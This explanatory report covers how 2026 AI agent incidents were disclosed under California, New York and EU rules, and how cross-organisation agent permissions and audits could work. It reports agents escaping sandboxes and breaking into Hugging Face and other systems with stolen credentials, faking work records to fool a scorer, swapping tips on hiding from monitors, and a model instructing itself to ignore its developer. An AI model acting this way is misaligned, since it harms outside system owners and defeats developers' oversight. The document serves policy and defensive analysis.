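But evaluators fill their simulations with realistic details, so an agent that encounters a real company has good reason to think the company is simulated too. Mythos 5 made that mistake even while strangers' computers were installing its package. As simulations become more convincing, developers can rely less on the model to recognise the real world and stop, so the test depends more on a barrier that works whatever the model believes.

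## Who has to be told when an AI system reaches outside?

No AI statute in force requires a developer whose agents break into a computer to tell the computer's owner. California's law requires reports to the state only for a narrow class of events, and the EU's rules require reports to regulators. Data-breach laws protect people whose data leaks, but they mainly require the organisation that was broken into to report the intrusion, which it may not have noticed. Owners and the public learned most of what they know about the 2026 incidents from voluntary disclosure or from outsiders who investigated.

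### How the incidents became known

Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July, three days after it ended the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face blamed an autonomous system of AI agents but did not know which model powered it. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. According to KQED, OpenAI had coincidentally just disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub.

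| Date | Who disclosed | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | The public | A breach by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face | The agents were OpenAI's |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The public | The same |
| 27 July | Anthropic | The affected organisations | Its models had entered their systems |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The public | The name of the flawed software, and the use of four accounts on other services |
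| 30 July | Anthropic | The public | Its three incidents |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators | The public | Detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack |
| 4 September | Outside researchers | The public | The activity on DSEwiki |
| 11 September | Outside researchers | The public | Activity on RubyGems, a software registry |
| 16 September | OpenAI | The public | Six more incidents and a reporting procedure |

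Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, about three months before Anthropic told anyone affected. The wiki activity began in May, and the public learned of it about three months later. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

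Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full the statement OpenAI made on 5 September. OpenAI said it had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, which meant contacting the victim and telling the public quickly. It had classified the wiki activity as misalignment, which it had historically treated as a research question and described in technical publications. That classification made sense inside the company, but the wiki's host needed the same information either way.

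### California's definition of a critical safety incident

SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

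1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury". Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. Nobody is known to have stolen any in the 2026 cases, or to have been hurt.
2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". None of the cases came close to the law's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage.
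3. "Loss of control of a frontier model", if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents in July, but the attack injured nobody.
4. A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around that developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

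Only the provision on deception could cover an intrusion that hurt nobody and did not cause a disaster. That provision partly fits the Hugging Face attack, because some agents faked records of their work to fool the automated scorer. California could argue that the scorer was part of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI could reply that a scorer only marks a test and that investigators found little sign of agents deceiving people. It could also argue that an agent that escapes through a software flaw defeats a control without deceiving anyone.

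The exclusion for evaluations would probably not help OpenAI, since ExploitGym was a test of hacking. The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced in July, would exclude far more. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require reports only for events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing".

Increased catastrophic risk may be the hardest part to establish. Hundreds of agents worked together to break into a company, which is some evidence of a larger danger, but their goal was a better test score. KQED is probably right that SB 53 did not require a report, though the question is closer than its article suggests. OpenAI's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities anyway.

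Anthropic's incidents fit the provision less well, because Claude misjudged whether its targets were real but did not mislead Anthropic. On DSEwiki, agents exchanged tips on hiding from human monitors, which would matter under the provision if the agents then used those tips against OpenAI. Their backup pages frustrated a moderator, but the moderator did not work for OpenAI.

The incidents most likely to require a report may be ones that affected no outsider. The provision protects a developer's oversight of its own model, so a model that openly breaks into a stranger's server can fall outside it. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that wrote instructions into its own summaries telling itself to ignore messages from its developer. That model and the internal agents that were able to switch off OpenAI's monitoring come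 close to what the provision describes, although California would still have to show the increased risk of catastrophe.

A report under SB 53 gives the date of the incident, a short, plain description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face or the wiki's host could have told the state what they knew. The state may pass reports to other agencies, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information each year from 2027. The statute does not require the developer or the state to inform the victim.

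### New York's 72 hours

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a much shorter deadline for reporting the same events. New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026) repeats California's four kinds of incident almost word for word, including the exclusion for evaluations designed to bring out deception. A repeat of the Hugging Face attack would therefore fall outside New York's definition if the original fell outside California's.

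New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its own conclusion. If an attack like July's qualified and the developer found the evidence on 20 July, it would have until 23 July to report in New York and until 4 August in California.

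Both deadlines depend on what the developer knows, which favours companies that do not look for incidents. Anthropic's records contained evidence of an April intrusion, but Anthropic found it only when it searched them in July. Even if both laws had covered the incident, a report filed promptly in July would have been on time. Each law requires a large developer to publish how it identifies incidents, but neither sets a deadline for reading its logs.

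New York may be able to fix some of this without new legislation. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out that the new office receiving the reports, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can make rules requiring more reporting or publication. The reports will be exempt from public disclosure, as in California, but the office will start publishing anonymised summaries in 2028.

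### The EU's deadlines

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to be reported. The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives more detail. Its deadlines, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, run from the day a company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident.

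| Type of harm | First report due within | Known cases from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | None |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days | Hugging Face; arguably Anthropic's incidents |
| A person's death | 10 days | None |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | None clearly |

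A company must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. It must then update the report at least every four weeks and file a final one, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code is broader than the American statutes because it covers serious cyberattacks in which nobody is hurt and applies throughout "the entire model lifecycle", including testing.

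OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but not the wiki activity, according to Euractiv. The wiki activity fits none of the four categories well. The wiki is not critical infrastructure, nobody died, and the weekends a volunteer spent deleting pages hardly amount to serious harm to property. A cybersecurity breach comes closest, since the agents reportedly used a flaw in the site to write on it. But anyone can edit the wiki's pages, so it is hard to call the breach serious. The Next Web also concludes that the Code has a gap here, but points out that OpenAI was wrong to suggest it had no reporting standard.

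The Code uses the term "near miss" for a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. Companies need to include data on a near miss only when they report a serious incident that appears connected to it. At most, OpenAI might have had to mention the wiki in its report on Hugging Face.

The activity on RubyGems, a public registry for software written in Ruby, is harder to classify. Researchers said that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report. If the agents tried to break in and failed, this would probably be a near miss under the Code. A serious break-in would have required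 a report within five days.

The Act's exclusion for research and testing also makes it less certain whether an incident must be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the July attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The case for reporting the July attack is stronger because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was publicly available.

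### What the AI Office has asked for

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after deciding that the documents they had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports this, based on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

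In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) calls this an investigation and reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. A request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses to answer, or answers misleadingly, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

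Companies may hesitate to report if they expect regulators to use the report against them. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* leaves open whether this will hold in practice.

### Why the duty usually falls on the victim

Data-breach laws were written to deal with criminal intruders, who will not report themselves, so the laws require the organisation that held the data to report the breach. That organisation is also best placed to know whose data it was.

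Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that controls the personal data must notify a regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high. California gives a business 30 days to tell residents that an intruder has acquired their unencrypted personal information.

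The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires organisations in important sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident affecting them. American companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cyberattack on themselves within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. According to KQED, no comparable rule requires AI developers to disclose such incidents to the public.

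Unlike a typical intruder, the developer of an escaped agent is a known company with detailed records of the intrusion, while the victim may know nothing about it. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed. Hugging Face did notice, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but could not tell whose agents they were. A victim that can't identify the developer can report a breach, but it can't ask the developer what the agents copied or where the copies are now.

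If a developer doesn't tell the victim about a breach, the victim's own report can also be delayed, because its deadline generally starts when it learns of the breach. If the company database that Claude Opus 4.7 entered included personal details, the company could tell the people concerned only after it had heard from Anthropic or found the intrusion itself.

Breach law does not help the wiki's host at all, since agents that fill a site with messages have not taken anyone's personal data.

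### OpenAI's voluntary procedure

OpenAI's reporting framework of 16 September covers incidents that the statutes don't cover, including ones like the wiki incident. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because there is "no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards".

Any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment. The company's safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks. If a case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI promises to publish it within six business days. If it needs a minor investigation, OpenAI promises to publish it within 12. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer, and Fried and Sabin mention no deadline for them. An employee who disagrees with a decision to keep an incident private can take it to senior leadership.

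A case can qualify even if nobody is injured, and OpenAI says it leans towards publishing when an incident's significance is uncertain. But the slow track is generally for complex cases involving third parties, which include most intrusions into other people's computers. OpenAI may issue an initial notice in these cases but doesn't have to. It can also withhold details for security or legal reasons, and the people who make these decisions all work for OpenAI.

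The first six reports included some old cases. In October 2025 and January 2026, models uploaded data and an image from their tasks to public file-hosting services without asking the user. They did this to get citations or image-search results. The public learned of the October upload 11 months later.

According to Xinhua, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. In press accounts of its response to the lawsuit, OpenAI points to its published reports and new framework but does not dispute or explain either figure.

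The figures are hard to interpret without the list of incidents. A loss of control could mean another attack on an outside company, or an agent posting on a forbidden message board within OpenAI's own network. Some undisclosed cases may still be under investigation. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI broke SB 53, since losing control of a model is not reportable by itself if nobody is hurt. If the figures are right, a developer can know of dozens of such incidents and have no duty to tell California about most of them.

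The lawsuit may also make developers less open about incidents. OpenAI gave investigators the larger figure, and the state is now using it in court. Other developers may respond by defining incidents more narrowly or keeping fewer records of them, unless the law requires them to count every incident.

### The owner, the regulator and the public

Owners, regulators and the public need different information, so a single notice can't serve all of them. A system owner needs a list of the affected accounts and credentials, which would be dangerous to publish. A regulator needs enough detail to compare incidents across companies and step in if necessary. The public mainly needs to know what happened, how often similar incidents happen and whether the developer has fixed the cause.

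| Audience | Rules that serve it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the affected system | The developer's voluntary practice; a contract, if there is one | No AI statute requires notice |
| Regulator | SB 53; RAISE from 2027; the EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The American laws mostly require injury or disaster; the EU's threshold is unclear |
| Public | OpenAI's framework; breach laws, for people whose data leaked | The developer decides what to publish; official reports are confidential |

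The owner of the affected service has the most urgent need to be told and the weakest legal protection. OpenAI said in July that it would continue to notify service owners directly, and Anthropic told the organisations affected by its incidents before it told the public. These steps were voluntary, and DSEwiki's host says no such notice reached him.

Negligence law might fill part of this gap. American courts can require someone who has created a danger, even innocently, to take reasonable care to prevent further harm, and a warning may be the obvious way to do that. A developer that knew its agents had copied a company's passwords, and said nothing while criminals used them, could be liable for the later losses. But a lawsuit is a poor substitute for a notification deadline, because it comes after the harm and because an owner who never learns of the intrusion will not sue.

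### Early disclosure and unpatched flaws

Disclosing a flaw before it is fixed can help criminals. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a product that other companies also use to store and fetch software packages. If OpenAI had explained the flaw publicly on 21 July, attackers could have used it against those companies before the maker had a fix. OpenAI instead reported the flaw privately to the maker and named the product a week later. This follows OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, under which it prefers to report flaws privately and avoids public bug trackers by default.

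The danger of helping attackers justifies withholding technical details, but rarely concealing the whole incident. On 21 July OpenAI told the public whose agents had attacked Hugging Face and that they had escaped through a flaw in a package service. This gave attackers a hint about what kind of software to examine, but no method for exploiting it.

Early disclosure also helped in July. Hugging Face announced its breach before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI made the connection four days later. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity, while California says OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records, and two organisations then learned of intrusions they had missed. They would probably have found out later, or never, if OpenAI had waited for its full technical report at the end of August.

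A developer should usually tell the system's owner about an incident before telling the public. For example, one log exposed someone's key to the FBI's crime statistics. Publishing the log's address would have let strangers use the key before its owner could cancel it. A developer can avoid this by first telling the owner and the maker of any flawed software, then publishing a brief notice, and adding the technical details once a fix is available.

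OpenAI's framework allows this sequence but sets no limit on how long security concerns can delay the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A similar limit would stop a slow software maker from delaying a developer's disclosure indefinitely.

OpenAI had little security reason to stay silent about the wiki. It could have used a notice to tell the owners of similar sites what to look for without explaining how the agents wrote to the wiki. Agents were still editing one of those sites, the teacher's chemistry wiki, in July.

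## How could permission be granted and checked between organisations?

Engineers already have standards for letting one organisation's software into another's systems, with limits on what it may do and for how long, and are now adapting them to AI agents. The standards suit agents that identify themselves and ask for access, but do little against an agent that uses someone else's password or visits a site with no login, as many agents did in 2026.

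A complete permission system has to identify the agent, show whom it acts for, limit what it may do, let the owner of the system being accessed check each request, and let someone withdraw the permission.

### Identifying the agent

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues propose giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier that links it to someone accountable. They think identifiers are most useful where a system can have a large effect, such as by making payments or contacting people, and they recommend limited trials. For example, a payment service could slow down requests without an identifier, but Chan and colleagues would still let agents without one use the service.

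An agent's identifier needs cryptography, because otherwise another agent could copy it. Usually the developer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs its messages with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also by Chan and colleagues, lists open questions, such as when an identifier should reveal the user and whether other people should be able to contact an agent through it. A contact address would have helped DSEwiki's moderator, who didn't know whose agents were filling the site. The paper also describes separate channels for agents' traffic, which would let a site shut out agents in an emergency and stay open to people.

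### Showing whom the agent acts for

OAuth is the standard behind the screens where a user can let an app read her calendar. She logs in to an authorisation server and approves the access, and the server gives the app a token. The app sends the token with each request to the service that holds the calendar. The app never receives her password, and she can cancel the token without changing the password.

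*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* uses the same calendar example to argue that permission for agents need not work very differently. It proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard, with credentials that describe the agent itself.

An existing extension already lets a token name both the person and the agent. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard also known as RFC 8693, set out how a program can trade one token for another. The new token can use either of two approaches:

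- Impersonation: the token identifies only the user, so the service can't tell her agent from her.
- Delegation: the token identifies the user and, separately, the agent acting for her.

Delegation is better for AI agents, because the service's records then show whether the user or her agent deleted a file. To get a token that names both, the agent has to present the user's token and prove its own identity, and the authorisation server can still refuse the request.

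### Limiting what the agent may do

An OAuth token has a scope field, which lists permitted actions in short labels that each service defines for itself. The token can also name the services that should accept it.

A token that covers several services grants every listed action at every one of them. Suppose an agent needs to read orders at one service and send messages through another. A single token for reading and writing at both would also let the agent change orders and read messages. Two separate tokens would grant only the two permissions it needs.

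Permission can also shrink each time one agent hands a task to another. If *S*ₖ is the set of permissions after *k* handovers, the rule is

*S*ₖ₊₁ ⊆ *S*ₖ,

so no agent can pass on more than it received. Jones and colleagues describe trading a token for a narrower one in this way, but their standard does not require it. The authorisation server has to enforce the rule.

### One order record for ten minutes

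Suppose Alder, a furniture maker, buys timber from Birch. Priya, a buyer at Alder, wants to know when order 4417 will arrive. Alder's agent will ask Birch's agent, which can look in Birch's order database. Birch owns the database, so Birch's authorisation server issues the tokens.

At 09:00 Priya logs in to her Birch account and allows Alder's agent to read her company's orders until 17:00. At 10:00 Alder's agent sends its question and its token to Birch's agent. Birch's agent sends that token to the authorisation server, proves its identity, and receives a second token that covers one order for ten minutes.

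| Field | Meaning | Token for Alder's agent | Token for Birch's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Server that issued the token | `login.birch.example` | `login.birch.example` |
| `sub` | Person the agent acts for | `priya@alder.example` | `priya@alder.example` |
| `act` | Agent acting now | `buyer-agent.alder.example` | `service-agent.birch.example`, with Alder's agent nested inside as the earlier agent |
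| `may_act` | Agent that may take over | `service-agent.birch.example` | None |
| `aud` | System that should accept the token | `service-agent.birch.example` | `orders.birch.example` |
| `scope` | Permitted actions | `orders:read` | `order-4417:read` |
| `iat` | Time of issue | 09:00 | 10:00 |
| `exp` | Expiry | 17:00 | 10:10 |

Real tokens give times in seconds since the start of 1970, and the server signs the whole token so that nobody can alter a field.

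At 10:03 Birch's agent asks the database for order 4417. The database checks the signature and confirms that the token is for this database, has not expired and includes the order in its scope. The request is permitted, so the database returns the record and can list Priya and both agents in its log.

**A request outside the scope.** At 10:05 Alder's agent also asks about order 4418. The token is genuine and valid for another five minutes, but the database rejects the request because the token's scope covers only order 4417. Birch's agent can ask the authorisation server for a new token for 4418. If that order belongs to Alder, the server can issue one, since Priya allowed access to all of Alder's orders. If it belongs to another customer, the server should refuse, because Priya had no authority to grant access to it.

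At 10:06 Priya cancels her approval, and at 10:07 Birch's agent asks for order 4417 again. The database may well return it. Jones and colleagues explain that exchanging one token for another creates no lasting link between them, so cancelling the first doesn't automatically cancel the second. A database that checks only the signature and the expiry time will accept the new token until it expires at 10:10.

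The database can refuse the request at 10:07 only if it checks with the authorisation server that the token is still valid, and the server has already cancelled both tokens together. This check adds a message to every request, and the database can't complete it when the server is down. If Birch skips the check, the short expiry time limits the delay in Priya's withdrawal to four minutes, compared with almost seven hours for a token that lasted until 17:00.

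### Chains that cross several organisations

The example is easy because both agents rely on Birch's server. If Alder ran its own server, Birch would have to decide whether to believe Alder's statement that an agent works for Priya. RFC 8693 leaves that decision to the organisations. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) says that existing standards provide useful parts but no consistent way to represent these relationships across different kinds of token.

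Longer chains add another problem, because RFC 8693 requires a system to base access decisions on the person and the current agent, and lets it treat earlier agents only as information. If criminals took over Alder's agent, the rule would bar Birch's database from refusing a request on the grounds that the agent appeared earlier in the chain. Somebody would have to stop it at the authorisation server.

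*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes shared rules for preserving and checking the chain. It offers six versions, some revealing every agent and others only the current one. This proposal and McGuinness's are drafts by individual engineers, so companies can't yet assume a partner's software will follow either.

Payments need tighter limits than reading does. Suppose Alder has a daily limit of £1,000 and two of its agents each try to spend £800 at the same moment. If both check the limit before either pays, both payments go through. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving the money first and then issuing a credential that works only once. It also describes large companies' systems for agents' purchases, including one from Google in which the user signs an approval tied to the contents of a particular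 transaction.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to tools and data. Each tool runs on an MCP server, which the agent's software connects to.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) builds on OAuth. Its July 2026 rules require the agent's software to name the server it wants to use when it requests a token, and require that server to reject tokens intended for any other (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This protects users from dishonest tools. For example, if an agent uses a translation tool and a mail service, and the translation tool's operator sends the mail service the token it received from the agent, the mail service would refuse it. The protection depends on an authorisation server that can tie tokens to a recipient, and not every authorisation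 server can.

The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the protocol, says the July revision also strengthens checks on which authorisation server sent a response. When one agent deals with many organisations, weak checks could let software accept one organisation's approval as another's.

Two weaknesses remain. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, reports that developers still widely omit the steps that tie a token to one server, although naming the server has been compulsory since June 2025. MCP also does not require authorisation. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) labelled it "OPTIONAL", and WorkOS says the July revision kept it that way. Leaving authorisation out is reasonable for a public weather tool, but if an operator leaves it out of a tool that searches company files, any agent that can connect can search those files.

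### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has not yet produced a standard or a tested design for agent identity. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a talk on 10 November, that Booth and colleagues' February 2026 concept paper received more than 600 formal responses. The notice still described the demonstration project as "planned". According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project should lead to a practical guide based on products that companies can already buy.

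The responses suggest that today's identity systems need work. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST that users and agents expect finer control than they provide. Drawing on the public comments, NIST warned in August that many of the problems with agents have "plagued identity management systems for decades". Booth and three colleagues followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

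In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that the guidelines advise federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. The intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) that the government lacks a shared system for its own agents.

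NIST's demonstration project covers only agents inside an organisation. A finished guide could therefore help Birch manage its own agent, but it would not help a wiki's host recognise an agent from an organisation it doesn't know.

### How a website recognises an agent

The owner of an open website usually has no tokens to check but can state terms in robots.txt. This file sets rules for automated visitors by name, so it works only if a visitor gives its real name and follows the rules. Whether ignoring the file is unlawful depends partly on the country.

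*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains why sites struggle to recognise visitors. Any program can send a false name. Internet addresses are unreliable too, because cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers, so the Microsoft cloud addresses behind the DSEwiki edits did not show which customer had made the edits.

Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, and Major, who works at Google, are drafting a protocol for signed requests. It belongs to the Web Bot Auth project at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The protocol works in four steps:

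1. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs each request with the matching secret key and includes that web address.
3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. The site can then log, slow down, allow or block every request linked to that address.

A valid signature shows that someone with the operator's key signed the request. Meunier and Major stress that it does not show whether the agent is harmless or the request is authorised. Their protocol also leaves out delegation, so the site doesn't learn whom the agent acts for. The protocol is for honest operators who want sites to recognise them, so it doesn't stop an operator with a bad reputation from moving to a new web address.

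Anyone who intercepts a signed request can also reuse its signature elsewhere on the same site until it expires, because the signature in its basic form covers the site but not the particular page. The draft recommends a maximum lifetime of 24 hours. *web-bot-auth*, a blog post about the protocol, says Cloudflare recommends about one minute. If someone steals the secret key itself, the operator can only remove the public key from its web address and wait for sites to refresh their copies.

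The project is behind schedule. According to the same post, the group planned to submit its main specifications by 30 April 2026, but Meunier and Major's protocol was still a draft in September. That draft lists 11 programs that sign requests and three that check them on websites, though the number of programs is a poor guide to how many people use them. Meunier and Major also say that most web requests carry no signature. OpenAI's public ChatGPT agent does sign its requests, so OpenAI already had the technology when its research agents were editing wikis.

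### Would these tools have stopped the agents of 2026?

A stolen credential is less useful if it is short-lived or bound to one agent. A short-lived credential expires before most thieves find it. An agent-bound credential works only with a secret key that stays on the agent's machine, so a thief who copies only the credential can't use it.

| What the agents did | Signed requests | Short-lived or agent-bound credentials |
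|---|---|---|
| Entered Hugging Face with exposed credentials | No help | Would probably have blocked this way in |
| Exploited software flaws at Hugging Face and in Meta's case | No help | Little help |
| Got in through weak passwords in Anthropic's tests | No help | Would have helped if they had replaced the passwords |
| Published a package on PyPI from a new account | Would have helped if PyPI asked agents to identify themselves | No help with the account; some help with the credentials the package stole |
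| Took FBI crime figures with other people's keys | Might have shown who was using the keys | Would probably have blocked it |
| Filled DSEwiki with messages | Would have shown whose agents they were | No help: the wiki asked for no credential |
| Overloaded a Vanderbilt news page | Would have let the university slow down one operator | No help |

Short-lived credentials would have helped most where people had left keys in public, because a ten-minute token pasted on a web page has normally expired by the time an agent reads it. But OpenAI's agents also entered Hugging Face through software flaws, which bypass the credential check. Once they controlled a machine, they could use any credentials it held, including those tied to that machine. Frequent expiry would have forced them to keep renewing their access and given Hugging Face more chances to cut them off, though it might not have stopped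 them.

The PyPI case has a similar limit. PyPI already offers programmers publishing tokens that last 15 minutes. These protect established projects from thieves but don't stop a newcomer from opening an account and publishing malware. If the security company had tied the credentials to its scanner, Claude Mythos 5 could not have used them elsewhere, but its package could still have used them from the scanner.

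Signed requests would have helped most with the wikis. OpenAI could have signed its agents' requests as they left its network, where the agents couldn't remove the signature. DSEwiki's host would then have known in May whose agents they were, and could have blocked OpenAI's web address instead of leaving a moderator to delete pages one at a time.

The exit from the developer's network is also the best place to stop agents from using borrowed credentials. A gateway there could hold the credentials that an agent is allowed to use and add them to approved requests, so the agent would never see them. It could reject every request that contained another password or key. This would have stopped agents from using strangers' keys on the FBI's site, and the FBI would not have needed to change anything.

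A gateway protects outsiders only if the agents can't take it over the way they took over OpenAI's package service in June. The voluntary US guidance *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) calls on companies to verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents after an incident. OpenAI patched the known flaws before it resumed its tests in July, but that was not enough.

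### Privacy

Proof of permission reveals information. In the example, Birch learns from the token that Priya placed the request and that Alder uses an agent for purchasing. Jones and colleagues advise including as little personal data as possible, and suggest a pseudonym in some cases. A long chain can also expose a company's suppliers and internal systems, so it is useful that Prasad and colleagues offer versions that hide part of the chain.

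A key that belonged to one person would let sites track that person across the open web. Meunier and Major recommend keys that stand for a company or a role. A site then knows that OpenAI's agent visited but not which customer sent it, so it depends on OpenAI's logs to trace an abusive user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could also use identifiers to single out particular agents and their users.

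### Gatekeeping and small sites

Anyone with a web address can publish a key for signed requests without approval from a central body. But site owners must still decide which unfamiliar addresses to admit, and most owners will probably adopt a list from a large company. Cloudflare and Amazon employees helped write a proposal for a registry of agents that sign their requests, according to *web-bot-auth*.

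Agents that identify themselves honestly are the easiest for sites to block. Perplexity's refusal to let Amazon recognise its Assistant made commercial sense, because Amazon would have blocked the Assistant. If sites use identification mainly to shut out competitors, developers will have good reason not to identify their agents. Pattison and colleagues' principle that users may normally choose their own agent would reduce this problem, but only if site owners accepted it.

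*IDs for AI Systems* proposes keeping services open to agents without identifiers, and Meunier and Major say that a missing signature is not evidence against the sender. Sites can't reject every unsigned request, because ordinary people's browsers don't sign theirs. Sites still have to guess which unsigned visitors are automated, and a wrong guess can lock out a person.

A body that vouched for agents' identities could become a single point of failure. Websites depend on certificate authorities, companies that confirm a site's identity to browsers. In 2011 hackers broke into one, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* raises the question of how a system of agent identifiers could avoid the known problems of certificate authorities.

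Small sites are the least able to use any of this. To check signatures, a volunteer running one would have to install new software and let it fetch keys from addresses that strangers supply. Meunier and Major recommend limiting the size, duration and destination of those fetches, because attackers could otherwise abuse them. A company such as Cloudflare can check signatures for the site, but the site then depends on that company's judgement about whom to admit.

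DSEwiki was almost unused before the agents arrived, so its volunteer host had little reason to take on such work. Developers could instead block their test agents from writing to any outside site whose owner has not agreed to it. The agents could still read public pages, and site owners would not have to install anything.

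## What would an audit have to examine, and who could carry it out?

After an intrusion, an auditor has to establish which agent acted, under whose permission, on which system and with what credential, and who could have stopped it. The developers hold most of the evidence about the 2026 incidents, and they have largely decided who can see it and what those people can publish. Illinois will require independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. The EU's AI Office can already demand information, but an affected outsider usually has to sue to see a developer's logs.

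### The records an auditor needs

Ezell and colleagues identify three kinds of record that help explain an incident. Activity logs show what an agent received, wrote and did, including its chain of thought. System documentation and access show how the developer built and instructed the agent, and may let investigators run it again. The third kind is information about the agent's tools. Public incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as chains of thought, because companies contribute to them voluntarily. Ezell and colleagues therefore distinguish between what a developer should put in an incident report and what it should keep for investigators who ask.

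An intrusion into another organisation also calls for records of human decisions, such as contracts and responses to alerts.

| Question | Records | Difficulty in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | A transcript and a fixed identifier for each run | OpenAI's agents chose their own names on the message board |
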